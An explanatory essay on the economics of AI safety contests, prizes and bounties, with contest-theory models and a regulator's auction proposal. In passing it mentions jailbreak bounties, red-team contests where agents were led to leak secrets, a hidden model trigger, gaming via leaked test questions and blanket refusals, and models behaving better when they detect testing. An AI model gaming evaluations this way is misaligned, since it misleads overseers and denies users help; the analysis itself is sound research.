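# Contests and prizes for drawing safety effort from AI developers

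## What a safety contest is and who competes in it

In a contest, several parties spend effort they cannot recover, and their rewards depend on how their results compare or on who succeeds first. *An Introduction to Contests* gives the examples of chefs who want a Michelin star and nations that fight over territory. Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies such situations. Konrad's *Strategy and Dynamics in Contests* treats advertising, litigation, patent races and war together because in all of them players cannot recover their effort, whether they win or lose.

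People also set up contests on purpose, to get something made. Kalil (2006) gives two examples in *Prizes for Technological Innovation*, a policy paper for the Brookings Institution. In 1714 the British Parliament offered a prize for a precise way to determine a ship's longitude. In 2004 the aerospace designer Burt Rutan and his team won the $10 million Ansari X Prize for flying a craft to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. More recently, companies, governments and charities have offered AI safety prizes to people who can make a chatbot misbehave, teams that build tests for dangerous behaviour, and researchers with new ideas about training. It is harder to say whether such prizes draw costly safety work out of the firms that build the systems, since those firms are mostly not the ones competing.

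### The terms

A tournament is a contest that pays competitors by rank, regardless of the size of the gaps between them. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1979) uses the example of a tennis match, where the organisers fix the winner's and loser's prizes before play. Other contests reward reaching a target. Challenge Works (2026), which designs and runs prizes, distinguishes "first-past-the-post" competitions, which pay whoever first achieves a stated result and so favour speed, from "best-in-class" competitions, which pay the best performer at a deadline and need more elaborate judging.

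A bounty is a standing offer to pay for each valid finding, without ranking the finders. It is a borderline case of a safety contest because two finders compete only when they are looking for the same flaw and the sponsor pays whoever reports it first.

Safety effort means the money, compute and skilled time that go into making a system less likely to cause harm. True safety is how rarely and how mildly a system causes harm in actual use. The judges of a contest do not observe true safety directly, so they award prizes based on a score, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Gaming is effort that raises the score without raising true safety. For example, a developer might train its model on leaked test questions or, if the judges count only refusals, make the model refuse every request containing the word "poison", even one about a pesticide label.

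### Why a sponsor would hold one

A sponsor that knows what it wants but not how to get it can name the goal and leave the method open. Kalil's example is the Orteig Prize of 1919, which offered $25,000 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris. Charles Lindbergh won it in 1927, flying alone in a single-engine plane, although the conventional wisdom was that the crossing would require a heavy aircraft with several engines and a large crew. A sponsor that had specified the aircraft would probably have excluded him.

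The sponsor may also not know whom to hire. Challenge Works notes that a grant-maker has to guess at the outset which applicant is the most capable, whereas a prize lets capable people select themselves. *AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026), a forum essay, applies this to safety research, where applicants know things about their own prospects that they cannot credibly signal. Credentials don't help much with some of the work either. A procurement office would probably not have considered a lawyer from Melbourne, but *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one was the top performer on an early platform for attacking chatbots.

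Outsiders can seldom observe a developer's effort. If a developer announces that it has put a tenth of its compute into safety, a regulator has little means of checking the figure, let alone whether the compute did anything useful. Paying for results is also difficult when results are hard to measure. Lazear and Rosen suggest that a ranking may be easier to observe than a level. Firms pay salesmen by the piece because their sales are easy to count, while business executives, whose output is much harder to measure, compete for promotion. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, adds a legal difficulty. A court often cannot verify the outcome of research, so a contract that promises payment for a good outcome is hard to enforce. A research tournament avoids this problem by fixing the prize in advance. The sponsor must pay someone whatever the outcome, so it gains nothing by understating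 the quality of the best entry.

Alternatives to contests include grants, minimum standards and liability. A grant pays for the attempt, even if it fails. NASA gave Lockheed Martin more than $900 million to build the X-33, a demonstrator for a reusable spacecraft. The programme ended without success, and Kalil writes that nobody expected the company to return the money. A minimum standard requires every developer to reach a set level but doesn't reward any for exceeding it. Liability makes a developer compensate people after it has harmed them.

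Safety standards and liability both have weaknesses that a contest can partly avoid. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) that regulation misses the right level of care because the regulator knows too little about the risk, and that liability misses it because an injurer may escape suit or be unable to pay in full. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) added administrative costs to these weaknesses. Judging a contest takes less knowledge than setting a standard, since the judges only have to decide which entries are safer, not how safe is safe enough. A contest also rewards care before anyone is hurt, which matters if the possible harm exceeds what any firm could pay. But a contest sets no minimum level of safety, so if all the competing systems are dangerous, the winner may well be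 dangerous too. This is a good reason to use a contest in addition to a standard rather than in place of one.

Contests pay only the winners, and only after they win, so entrants have to fund their own work first. Kalil gives the example of a high-energy physics prize that would require physicists to raise billions for an accelerator. A safety prize that required large amounts of compute would similarly shut out university groups. Competitors also repeat one another's work, and OscarD points out that prizes discourage them from sharing early results and failed directions, which safety researchers would often like to see.

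A prize can attract far more spending than it pays out. The X Prize Foundation estimates that its $10 million purse brought in at least $100 million of private investment, much of it from people who wanted the publicity. Reputation may matter more than cash for AI developers too. But Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022), in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, found little empirical work on the effect of prizes. Four years later, Challenge Works still reported a lack of robust evidence, though it has an interest in finding more. Few studies can show that the winning work would not have happened without the prize.

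### Four kinds of safety contest

What a contest can do to an AI developer depends on who does the work in it.

In the most direct kind of safety contest, developers compete with one another on the safety of their own models. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a regulator run such a contest. Companies would submit models for approval, and the regulator would enforce a threshold and give a further reward to models that comply better than their peers. Public rankings are already contests of this kind, with reputation as the only prize. The Future of Life Institute, a US think tank, publishes its *AI Safety Index* (2026) twice a year, grading nine companies in six areas. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+ and the French developer Mistral came last.

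A company could rise in the index by publishing more about a model that is no safer than before, since ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing and nine concern current harms. Companies can also disregard the index. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral replied that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models, and four of the nine companies, including Mistral, did not answer the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the same edition's finding that the largest developers had weakened key safety commitments. This suggests that ranking alone is a weak incentive, though nobody knows how the companies would have behaved without it.

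Outsiders can compete to break a developer's models. A red-team contest pays participants for making a system fail in specified ways. The one that Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, ran with the UK AI Security Institute awarded $171,800 to people who got AI agents to misbehave, for example by revealing secrets. Bounty programs pay for similar work one finding at a time. OpenAI (2026) offers $50,000, double its earlier reward, for a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats its models' safeguards throughout a preset biosafety challenge. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company also pays up to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws in its security.

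Teams can compete to build defences or benchmarks that developers might use. A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, ran a benchmark competition called SafeBench. It drew nearly a hundred entries and divided $250,000 among eight new benchmarks, according to *AISN 53*, an issue of the center's newsletter. The judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easily others could evaluate the measurements.

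Researchers can also compete by submitting ideas. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wanted ways to train a model to answer honestly whenever it knows the answer. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a promising strategy, at the organisers' discretion.

Developers can win prize money only in a contest among developers. When outsiders, builders or researchers compete instead, the developer may well help fund the prizes, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did for Gray Swan's 2025 contest. Such a contest can draw safety effort from the developer only indirectly.

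One way a contest can draw safety effort from developers is by embarrassing them. Gray Swan ranked the 22 models in its contest by the share of conversations in which an attack succeeded, and a developer that placed poorly could lose customers or prompt a regulator to step in. Developers can easily avoid this embarrassment, however. Seven of the 22 models appeared under code names at their developers' request, and participants in OpenAI's biological bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement.

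The developers that sponsored Gray Swan's contest received the complete set of attacks, which they could use to build tests for their next models. A confidential bounty gives a developer the same sort of information without publicity. In both cases, the developer decides what to do with the information, and fixing the weaknesses takes engineering time that could be spent on other work.

Ready-made fixes require the least work from the developer. A working defence, a benchmark or a sound training idea makes safety cheaper, and a firm that would not have paid to invent one may still adopt it. But the firm may also cut its own safety spending by as much as the fix is worth, in which case the outsiders' effort only replaces the developer's. A sponsor can therefore run a contest that attracts thousands of entrants and pays out its whole purse while developers' own safety effort stays the same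 or falls.

### A bridge and a chatbot

Contest theory assumes that effort produces quality and that judges can see quality. The entrant who works harder therefore tends to make the better entry, and the better entry tends to win. Lazear and Rosen build both assumptions into the first lines of their model. A worker's output is *q* = *μ* + *ε*, where *μ* is the worker's investment in skill and *ε* is luck that averages out to zero, and the worker with the larger *q* wins the larger prize. A worker who invested less can win a single contest by luck, but no worker can expect to be luckier than another.

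Both assumptions look reasonable for a prize that rewards the footbridge design carrying the heaviest load on a given weight of steel. Engineers understand what makes a truss strong, so extra hours of calculation fairly reliably produce a stronger design. The judges add weight to a prototype until it gives way and record the load. The test leaves out wind and corrosion, but the sponsor can add tests for those, and entrants have few ways to raise their scores other than building a stronger bridge.

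A prize for the "safest" chatbot would be hard to judge. The harm that matters happens across a vast number of private conversations after the contest is over, and the worst of it may be rare, so the judges cannot test for it directly. The National Research Council's *Concerning Federally Sponsored Inducement Prizes in Engineering and Science* (1999) observed that a contest for the best entry is likely to need more complex and subjective judging than one with a defined objective, and "safest" is far from a defined objective. The judges cannot rely on existing measurements either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI, and that the standardised data needed to track progress on fairness, privacy and explainability do not exist. It also cites research in which gains in privacy reduced fairness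 and gains in safety reduced accuracy, so two honest judges who weigh these qualities differently could choose different chatbots.

Effort also improves quality less reliably for chatbots than for bridges. A developer trains a chatbot rather than assembling it part by part, and more training against a list of bad requests may do little to improve its responses to requests not on the list. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use.

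Success is easier to specify or check in some kinds of safety work than in others. OscarD thinks prizes are most promising for hardware that verifies how a data centre uses its chips, because a sponsor can specify in technical detail what the device must do. He also mentions a $50,000 competition to find a trigger that the organisers had hidden in a model, where an answer is easy to check. He is pessimistic about specifying a solution to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, and warns that people will game a large prize with poorly written conditions. A panel of expert judges does not remove this danger, because entrants can try to impress the panel.

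Judges in a red-team contest can award prizes for successful attacks with some confidence, because they can easily check whether, for example, an agent leaked a password. But the sponsor ultimately wants to know whether the model is safe, and a failure to find attacks is harder to interpret. The model may be safe, or the attackers may have been tired, unskilled or looking in the wrong place.

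## How the standard models turn a prize into effort

Suppose that more effort makes an entry better and that the judges can tell which entry is best. The effort a prize draws out then depends largely on how much luck affects who wins, because entrants have no reason to work hard if luck alone determines the winner. Economists use three standard models, which differ in how much luck they allow. In each, an entrant weighs its expected winnings against its costs and chooses its effort without seeing the others' choices. Economists then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no entrant could gain by changing only its own.

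### The Tullock contest

In a Tullock contest, an entrant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, as if each dollar of effort bought one raffle ticket. The economist Gordon Tullock used the model in 1980 to study lobbying.

Call the prize *V*. An entrant that spends *e* while its rivals together spend *E* expects to gain *V*·*e*/(*e* + *E*) − *e*. One more dollar raises its chance of winning by about *E*/(*e* + *E*)², so it keeps spending until that increase, multiplied by *V*, is worth exactly a dollar. If *n* entrants face the same costs, they all spend the same amount. Then *E* = (*n* − 1)*e*, and the condition gives *e* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². For a prize of $1 million:

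| Entrants | Each spends | Total spending | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 5 | $160,000 | $800,000 | $40,000 |
| 10 | $90,000 | $900,000 | $10,000 |

Going from two entrants to ten nearly doubles the total effort, but each entrant does little more than a third as much work. This matters if a useful result requires a minimum amount of work from a single team. If no team can build a useful test suite for less than $200,000, ten entrants who each put in $90,000 of effort will not produce one, even though their total is $900,000.

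*From Monopoly to Competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2021) uses a more general version, in which the organiser raises every effort to a power *τ* before working out the shares. The paper treats *τ* as a measure of how well the organiser can observe effort. Two equal entrants each spend *τV*/4 if *τ* is at most 2. At *τ* = ½, the $1 million prize draws a total of $250,000 in effort. At *τ* = 2, it draws the full $1 million, and the entrants expect to gain nothing. A sponsor with poor judges therefore gets less work for the same money, even if every entrant works honestly.

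### The rank-order tournament

Lazear and Rosen add luck to each worker's skill *μ*. Two workers compete, and the winner receives *W*₁ and the loser *W*₂. Skill costs *C*(*μ*), and each additional unit costs more than the last.

A little more skill changes the result only when the two workers' luck comes out nearly equal. Lazear and Rosen write *g*(0) for the density at zero of the difference in luck, which measures how likely such a close call is. In equilibrium each worker invests until

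*C*′(*μ*) = (*W*₁ − *W*₂)·*g*(0),

where *C*′(*μ*) is the cost of one more unit of skill. Only the gap between the prizes affects effort. Prizes of $1.5 million and $500,000 produce the same effort as prizes of $1 million and nothing, although the more generous pair may persuade more people to enter.

An invented example shows how much luck matters. Let skill be points on a test, let the winner receive $1 million and the loser nothing, and let *μ* points cost $500*μ*², so that the next point costs about $1,000*μ*. If luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, then *g*(0) = 1/(2*σ*√π). With *σ* = 10 this is 0.0282, so an extra point raises the chance of winning by 2.8 percentage points and is worth about $28,200. Each worker therefore stops at 28.2 points. Doubling *σ* to 20 halves the value of an extra point, so each worker stops at 14.1 points. Because the cost is quadratic,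 spending per worker falls from about $400,000 to about $100,000. A sponsor with enough money could restore the original effort by doubling the gap between the prizes.

However, less luck is not always better. With *σ* = 5, the formula gives 56.4 points, which would cost each worker about $1.6 million for an even chance at $1 million, so nobody would accept it. Lazear and Rosen point out that luck must play a large enough part for there to be an equilibrium in which each worker chooses a single level of effort.

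A sponsor could also pay for reaching a target instead of beating a rival. Only a worker's own luck then affects its result, and Lazear and Rosen show that a well-chosen target and gap give the same incentives as a tournament. But if a new safety test turns out much harder than anyone expected, every entrant may miss a target of 90 percent, while the ranking hardly changes. Economists call this kind of disturbance a common shock. Green and Stokey's *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* finds that when workers dislike risk, the best individual contracts beat the best tournament if there is no common shock, but the tournament does better if the shock is sufficiently unpredictable. The difficulty of new AI tests is often unknown, which is a fair argument for ranking developers rather than setting them a pass mark.

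### The all-pay auction

Without luck, both models become an all-pay auction, as Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) explain in *The all-pay auction with complete information*. The highest effort is certain to win, and every entrant bears its own cost. The regulator's auction that Bornstein and colleagues propose for AI is of this type.

Suppose two rivals each value the prize at 10. Neither can settle on a fixed effort. If one always spent 6, the other would spend slightly more and win, which would push the first to spend more still. Once spending approached 10, one of them would do better to drop out, and the other could then win with almost nothing. In equilibrium, each rival is therefore equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and 10. A rival that spends 6 wins 60 percent of the time, so it gets back 6 on average, the amount it spent. Each spends 5 on average, so together they spend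 10, the full value of the prize. Real entrants do not choose their effort at random, and experiments are needed to test whether they behave this way on average.

If the second rival values the prize at only 2, it will never spend more than 2, so the first never needs to either. The first spends any amount from 0 to 2 with equal likelihood, averaging 1. The second spends nothing 80 percent of the time and averages 0.2. *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* (Gale and Stegeman, 1994) gives the general formula for average total spending, (*x*₁ + *x*₂)*x*₂/(2*x*₁), where *x*₁ is the higher value. The total is 10 for values of 10 and 10, and 1.2 for values of 10 and 2.

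A low value can reflect a high cost of effort rather than indifference to the prize. Baye and colleagues show that the same numbers apply when two rivals want the prize equally but the work costs one of them five times as much. A small developer competing with a large one may be in that position. The small developer gives up most of the time because the large one can outspend it whenever it tries, and the large one then has little reason to work hard.

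Luck weakens this effect. In a Tullock contest with *τ* = 1, two equal rivals who each value the prize at 10 spend a total of 5, half as much as in the all-pay auction. Rivals who value it at 10 and 2 spend a total of 1.67, more than the all-pay auction's 1.2, because the weaker rival always has some chance of winning. Precise judging draws more effort than noisy judging from equal rivals, but can draw less from unequal ones. A sponsor should know how evenly matched the rivals are before it pays for better measurement.

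### Handicaps and exclusion

Gale and Stegeman suggest a remedy for a lopsided all-pay auction. The strong rival wins only if it outspends the weak one by a fixed margin, and otherwise the weak one takes the prize. If the prize is worth 10 to the strong rival and 2 to the weak one, the sponsor can set the margin just under 8. The strong rival then spends between 8 and 10, the weak one spends as before, and average total spending rises from 1.2 to nearly 9.2. All of the gain comes from the strong rival, which previously expected to keep most of the prize's value as profit.

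Lazear and Rosen also find that handicaps allow workers of different abilities to compete efficiently, provided that everyone knows the abilities in advance. Without that knowledge, they argue, workers will not sort themselves into separate leagues by ability, because the strong league offers better expected rewards at every level of investment and weak workers want to join it too. The organiser has to sort them by credentials or past results.

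A more drastic remedy is to bar the strongest entrant. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the lobbying process*, show that a politician may collect the most from lobbyists by excluding those who value the favour most. Suppose a third rival, who also values the prize at 2, joins the pair with values of 10 and 2. With all three competing, total spending averages at most 1.2. If the sponsor bars the strongest, the remaining two value the prize equally and spend an average of 2 between them.

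Gale and Stegeman reply that the result depends on a rule that the highest effort must win. A sponsor free to use a handicap never gains by barring the strongest entrant, since 9.2 is far better than 2. But the sponsor must then sometimes give the prize to a lower entry, and must not care who wins. A politician being lobbied may accept that, but a safety sponsor would sometimes have to name as winner a system that its own judges had found less safe, and the public might reasonably believe that the winner was the safest.

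Exclusion has a different drawback because it removes the strongest rival's effort, which falls from 1 to 0 in the example. The other two developers supply all the extra effort. If the strongest rival's models also have the most users, total effort can rise while most users become less safe. Both remedies also require the sponsor to know how strong each developer is, and a developer that expected a handicap would have reason to appear weaker than it is.

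### One prize or several

Moldovanu and Sela (2000), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, ask how a sponsor with a fixed prize budget should divide it to raise total effort. They model the contest as an all-pay auction with at least three entrants, each of whom knows their own ability but only the range from which the others' abilities are drawn. If each additional unit of effort costs an entrant the same as the last, or less, the sponsor should put the whole budget into a first prize. If each additional unit costs more (a convex cost), several prizes may do better.

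The reason is that a second prize has opposite effects on different entrants. Those of middling ability work harder because they have a realistic chance of winning it. The ablest entrants work less because they lose less by coming second. Moldovanu and Sela work through a case with three entrants, a purse of 1 and constant unit costs, in which the ablest possible entrant can work at half the cost of the least able. By their formulas, the ablest type exerts 1.55 units of effort for a single prize but only 0.61 if the sponsor splits the purse into two equal prizes. An entrant halfway along the range raises its effort from 0.30 to 0.42. The expected total for the three falls from 1.36 to 1.16.

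When the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, the case for a second prize is stronger. The ablest entrants are already working so hard that a weaker incentive reduces their effort relatively little, while the others can add effort more easily. In the same example with quadratic costs, the best split is about 63 percent for the first prize and 37 percent for the second. Moldovanu and Sela mention that the economist Avinash Dixit offers $20 to the student who keeps clapping longest at the end of his game theory course. They recommend more prizes because they found, in their own trials, that the pain of clapping is highly convex.

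*Effort-Maximizing Contests* extends the result to contests with many entrants. If costs are convex and the first bit of effort costs almost nothing, the sponsor should give a prize to nearly everyone. Deng and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Glazer and Hassin that if each extra dollar means less to an entrant than the last, the sponsor should pay equal prizes to all but the worst performer.

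Safety work probably has convex costs. Training a model to refuse an obviously dangerous request takes little work, whereas finding a failure that occurs once in a million conversations may take months. Convex costs favour offering developers several prizes rather than one, provided the sponsor wants to maximise total effort. Cash prizes would have very little effect on a large company's attitude to risk, but they might matter a good deal to an independent researcher who needs the income.

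### How many entrants

In the Tullock contest, adding entrants always raises total effort but lowers each entrant's effort. Taylor likewise finds that each researcher in a tournament works less as more contestants enter, and concludes that the sponsor should limit entry. Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, find that the best number of competitors is two for a large class of research contests.

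The Tullock formula helps explain how so small a number could be best. Suppose each entrant must spend $50,000 on equipment before any useful work begins, and the sponsor wants $900,000 of useful effort. Ten entrants would supply it for a $1 million prize, but each would expect to gain only $10,000 before paying for equipment. The sponsor would have to give each of them another $40,000, bringing the total cost to $1.4 million. Two entrants would supply the same effort for a $1.8 million prize. Each would expect to gain $400,000 after paying for equipment, so the sponsor could charge each of them that much to enter. Its net cost would be $1 million, which is $400,000 less because eight fewer entrants need equipment.

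This only works if the sponsor can identify the two most qualified contestants. Fullerton and McAfee therefore propose auctioning the places in the contest. They show that the usual auction formats generally fail to select the most qualified contestants, and they design one that does.

Moldovanu and Sela note, however, that limiting the number of entrants never helps in an all-pay auction with a single prize, where entrants look alike to the sponsor but privately know their own abilities. An additional entrant might be the most able, and the sponsor can find out only by letting them compete. In their example with quadratic costs and a single prize, they also find that the best entry fee is zero.

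So the case for a small field assumes that the sponsor can judge entrants' quality beforehand and that entering uses up resources. A contest to build hardware that verifies how a data centre uses its chips might fit, since the equipment is expensive and few firms could make it. A red-team contest fits badly, because attackers need little more than a computer and the Melbourne lawyer's success suggests that a sponsor would struggle to pick the best of them in advance.

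Entrants may also have several contests to choose from. Deng and colleagues show that rival sponsors who want as much total effort as possible need not attract entrants with easy contests that leave them a comfortable profit. If each sponsor runs the contest that would draw the most effort from contestants who had no other contest to enter, no sponsor gains by changing its contest. The result assumes that the contestants are identical and that each chooses only one contest.

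### The best entry or total effort

Most of these results assume that the sponsor wants to maximise total effort. Moldovanu and Sela defend this assumption by analogy with teaching. A professor who promised an A to the top student and a fail to everyone else might produce one excellent student while the rest stopped studying. But a sponsor that wants one working defence cares only about the quality of the best entry.

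Luck can help that sponsor, because more entrants mean more chances of an exceptional result. In the rank-order tournament with a single $1 million prize, quadratic costs and *σ* = 20, moving from two entrants to ten cuts each entrant's skill from 14.1 points to 7.7. But the expected luck of the luckiest entrant rises from about 11 points to 31, so the expected best output rises from 25.4 points to 38.5. Terwiesch and Xu (2008) made this argument for open innovation contests: a large and varied field can make up for the lower effort of each solver.

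The argument holds only if luck affects the quality of the entry itself, as when a chemist stumbles on a better compound. If luck affects only the measurement, the winning entry in the larger contest still scores 38.5, but its true quality is 7.7, about half that of the winning entry in the smaller one. A sponsor that sees only scores would conclude that the larger contest had worked better. This is a serious problem for contests in which many models take a noisy safety test, even if no one games the test.

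The sponsor's goal should also depend on who competes. When outsiders submit defences, developers can all adopt the best one and ignore the rest. But if developers submit their own models, people will keep using the ones that lose. The sponsor then cares about the safety of every model, and perhaps most about the least safe one, whose safety neither total effort nor the best entry measures.

### Several tests at once

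Safety has many parts, and a sponsor may want to compare developers on each. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, study two rivals who compete on several tests at once. Each test is a Tullock contest, and the prize depends on how many tests each rival wins. The rivals may have different costs, and the sponsor wants to maximize their total effort.

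Rivals' effort on a test depends on how likely that test is to decide who gets the prize. Suppose a contest has three tests, and the stronger rival wins each with probability ¾. Under majority rule, a given test is decisive only when the rivals split the other two, which happens with probability ⅜. If the sponsor instead gives the weaker rival a head start, so that the stronger one must win all three, a test is decisive whenever the stronger rival wins the other two, which happens with probability 9/16. Both rivals then work 50% harder than under majority rule.

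Fan and colleagues show that a head start of this kind, which may be zero, is the best rule if the sponsor can treat the rivals differently. If it must treat them alike, the best rule gives the whole prize to a rival that wins by a large enough margin and otherwise splits it equally. Treating them alike often draws just as much effort. With an odd number of tests, it does so as long as one rival's costs are no more than about 7.4 times the other's, so a sponsor of a reasonably even contest can avoid an awkward handicap.

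These results hold when effort has only a weak influence on each test, and that influence must be weaker the more tests the sponsor adds. With three tests, the guarantee for rules that treat the rivals differently requires the exponent *τ* to be at most ⅓. With many sharply judged tests, a rival at a slight disadvantage on each is almost certain to lose overall and may withdraw.

In equilibrium, both rivals spread their effort evenly across the tests. That is reassuring if the sponsor can score everything it cares about. The model leaves out any part of safety that nobody tests, so it cannot predict what happens to it.

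### Whether to reveal progress

A sponsor can publish results as they arrive or keep them secret until the end. It can also choose whether to announce how many people have entered. Deng and colleagues cite Myerson and Wärneryd's finding that total effort is generally higher when contestants know the number of entrants than when they have to guess.

The effect of announcing a success is more complicated when nobody knows whether the problem can be solved. A sponsor might offer a $1 million prize for a training method that reliably stops a model from deceiving its users. If the sponsor announces the first success immediately, everybody else can stop and save their money. But each month without an announcement suggests that the problem may be insoluble, and discouraged teams drop out. If the sponsor keeps successes secret, teams no longer read silence as a sign of failure, but the fear that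 someone has already won may discourage them.

*Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) analyses this problem. If the first team to succeed takes the whole prize, the sponsor does best to announce the success immediately. The sponsor can sometimes do better by hiding successes until a deadline and then splitting the prize equally among all the teams that have succeeded. A team that suspects a rival has already succeeded can still work for a share, and it cannot infer from the lack of announcements that its rivals have failed.

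Secrecy is useful here because contestants doubt that the problem can be solved. If the organisers have planted a flaw in a model and told everyone that it exists, contestants have less reason to give up when no one has announced a success, so the sponsor gains less from hiding the first one. The scheme also pays several teams for the same discovery, which is wasteful if the sponsor needs only one copy of the method. In safety research, however, a second independent success may be worth paying for as a check on the first.

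## Formal proposals for a regulator's safety contest

A regulator, unlike most prize sponsors, can forbid a developer to release a model. Bornstein and colleagues base their auction, the Compliance-Incentivized Regulatory-Centered Auction (CIRCA), on that power.

The proposal uses mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that produce a desired outcome when the people subject to them know things the rule-maker doesn't. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) takes the same approach to AI regulation, with the regulator as designer and model providers as the agents subject to the rules. In CIRCA, each developer privately knows how much it would gain from releasing its model and from winning the extra reward for safer models.

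### How the auction works

The regulator first announces a minimum safety level, a deadline for submissions, a release date and a premium, which might be a tax credit or faster approval. Each developer then decides how much to spend to make its model safer. Reaching the minimum level costs *p*. A developer cannot recover its spending if the regulator rejects its model.

After the deadline, the regulator tests the models and rejects any that fall below the minimum. It pairs the rest at random and gives the premium to the developer of the safer model in each pair. The other developer gets no premium but may still release its model. A developer that misses the deadline has to wait for the next auction.

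Under random pairing, the second-safest model earns no premium if it is paired with the safest, while a mediocre model may win one by being paired with a worse model. Bornstein and colleagues suggest two remedies. The regulator can redraw the pairs many times and pay each developer in proportion to its wins, or it can pay according to rank, with the developer of the median model receiving half the premium. Either way, developers can expect about the same premium as before at any given level of safety, so their incentives hardly change.

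### Why a minimum standard alone yields the minimum

Suppose the regulator sets a minimum and offers no premium. A developer that spends less than *p* loses its money, and one that spends more gets nothing for the excess. It therefore spends exactly *p* if releasing the model is worth more than that, and otherwise stays out. This is the first theorem in the paper. If *p* is 0.5, a developer that values release at 0.9 spends 0.5, and so does one that values it at 0.6. (Bornstein and colleagues scale all amounts so that release and premium together are worth at most 1 to any developer.)

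For properties without a continuous scale, they suggest a variant in which the regulator grades passing models High, Medium or Low. By the same reasoning, a developer aiming for a Medium has no incentive to build anything better than the worst model that earns one.

### What the premium adds

With a premium, a developer's best spending depends on how much it values winning compared with its rivals. Call that value *v*, and let *F*(*v*) be the share of entrants that value the premium at less than *v*. If developers that value the premium more also spend more, a developer with value *v* beats a randomly chosen rival with probability *F*(*v*). The second theorem gives its equilibrium spending:

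*p* + *v*·*F*(*v*) − ∫₀ᵛ *F*(*z*) d*z*

Bornstein and colleagues derive the formula by asking what a developer would gain if it spent as though its value were slightly higher. It would overtake a few more rivals, and the extra chance of winning, multiplied by *v*, must equal the extra cost. Adding up these small increases in cost from zero to *v* gives the formula. The term *v*·*F*(*v*) is the developer's expected winnings, and the integral is the part it keeps as profit.

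For example, suppose entrants' values for the premium are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Then *F*(*v*) = 2*v*, and the formula reduces to *p* + *v*². If *p* is 0.5, a developer with *v* = 0.3 spends 0.59. It beats 60 percent of rivals, so it expects to win 0.18 in return for spending 0.09 more than *p*. If it spent as much as a developer with a value of 0.4, it would win 80 percent of the time but pay 0.16 more than *p*, which would reduce its expected profit from 0.09 to 0.08. Spending as much as a developer with a value of 0.2 would also reduce it to 0.08.

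Average spending in this example is 0.583, about 17 percent above the minimum. But a developer with a value of 0.05 spends only 0.0025 more than the minimum. The developers that care least about winning the premium do the least extra work for it, and their models are probably the least safe on the market. The minimum standard therefore has to provide almost all the protection for users of those models.

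The premium also brings in more developers. A developer that values release at 0.45 would stay out if *p* were 0.5 and there were no premium. If it also values the premium at 0.3, it expects a further profit of 0.09 from the contest, so it enters. Bornstein and colleagues count higher participation as a success. But in their model, a developer that stays out releases nothing and harms nobody, so the extra entrants add products rather than safety. They would add safety only if they would otherwise release illegally, a possibility the model leaves out.

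All developers in the model also pay the same price for a given level of safety, so the winner is the developer that values the premium more, not the one better at making models safe. A real contest might reward skill as well, but the theorem does not cover that case.

### Simulations and image classifiers

Bornstein and colleagues report that CIRCA increases spending on compliance by up to 20 percent and participation by up to 15 percent, compared with a minimum standard alone. They calculated both figures from their model by assuming a distribution for the values that developers place on release and on the premium, then evaluating their formulas at different levels of *p*. They also simulated 100,000 auctions and found that a developer did worse if it departed from the recommended spending by up to 50 percent in either direction. The simulation is a check on the algebra, but no firm took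 part, so nobody knows whether real developers would respond in the same way.

The 20 percent increase is also in spending, not safety. If the cost of safety rises with the square of the safety level, raising spending by 18 percent, from 0.5 to 0.59, makes the model only about 9 percent safer.

The model is based on the assumption that safety always increases with spending. Bornstein and colleagues tested this once, on image classifiers that predict a person's gender from a photograph. They trained the classifiers on FairFace, a set of photographs of faces, and varied the share of training images that showed people from a racial minority, with a larger share representing higher spending. They measured the gap in "equalized odds", which is smaller when a classifier's rates of correct and mistaken answers are similar across racial groups. They repeated the training ten times with different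 random starting points.

The average gap fell from 22.55 to 9.38 as the minority share rose from 5 to 50 percent. It fell at every step, as the assumption requires, but the drop was only 0.24 between 5 and 10 percent, compared with 3.34 between 10 and 15 percent. The experiment is reasonable evidence that better-balanced data make this kind of classifier fairer, but weak evidence about chatbots or agents, where the developer may not know what data would prevent the harm. Bornstein and colleagues also cite research in which larger models and longer computation at the time of use, both of which cost money, improved resistance to attack.

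The other assumption is that developers and the regulator test models on data from the same distribution. A developer then knows from its own tests, on average, what score the regulator will find, and a model cannot do well in those tests and badly in the regulator's. The paper defends this assumption by citing standardised data collection in drug trials and widely used benchmarks.

Its appendix suggests what to do if the assumption fails but derives no results. Developers could contribute some or all of their data to a common pool for the regulator's tests, but a developer that does so knows part of the test in advance and can train on it. Alternatively, the regulator could collect its own data, compare them with each developer's and gather more if the two differ greatly. Neither approach helps if the developers and the regulator use the same data and those data differ from what users ask.

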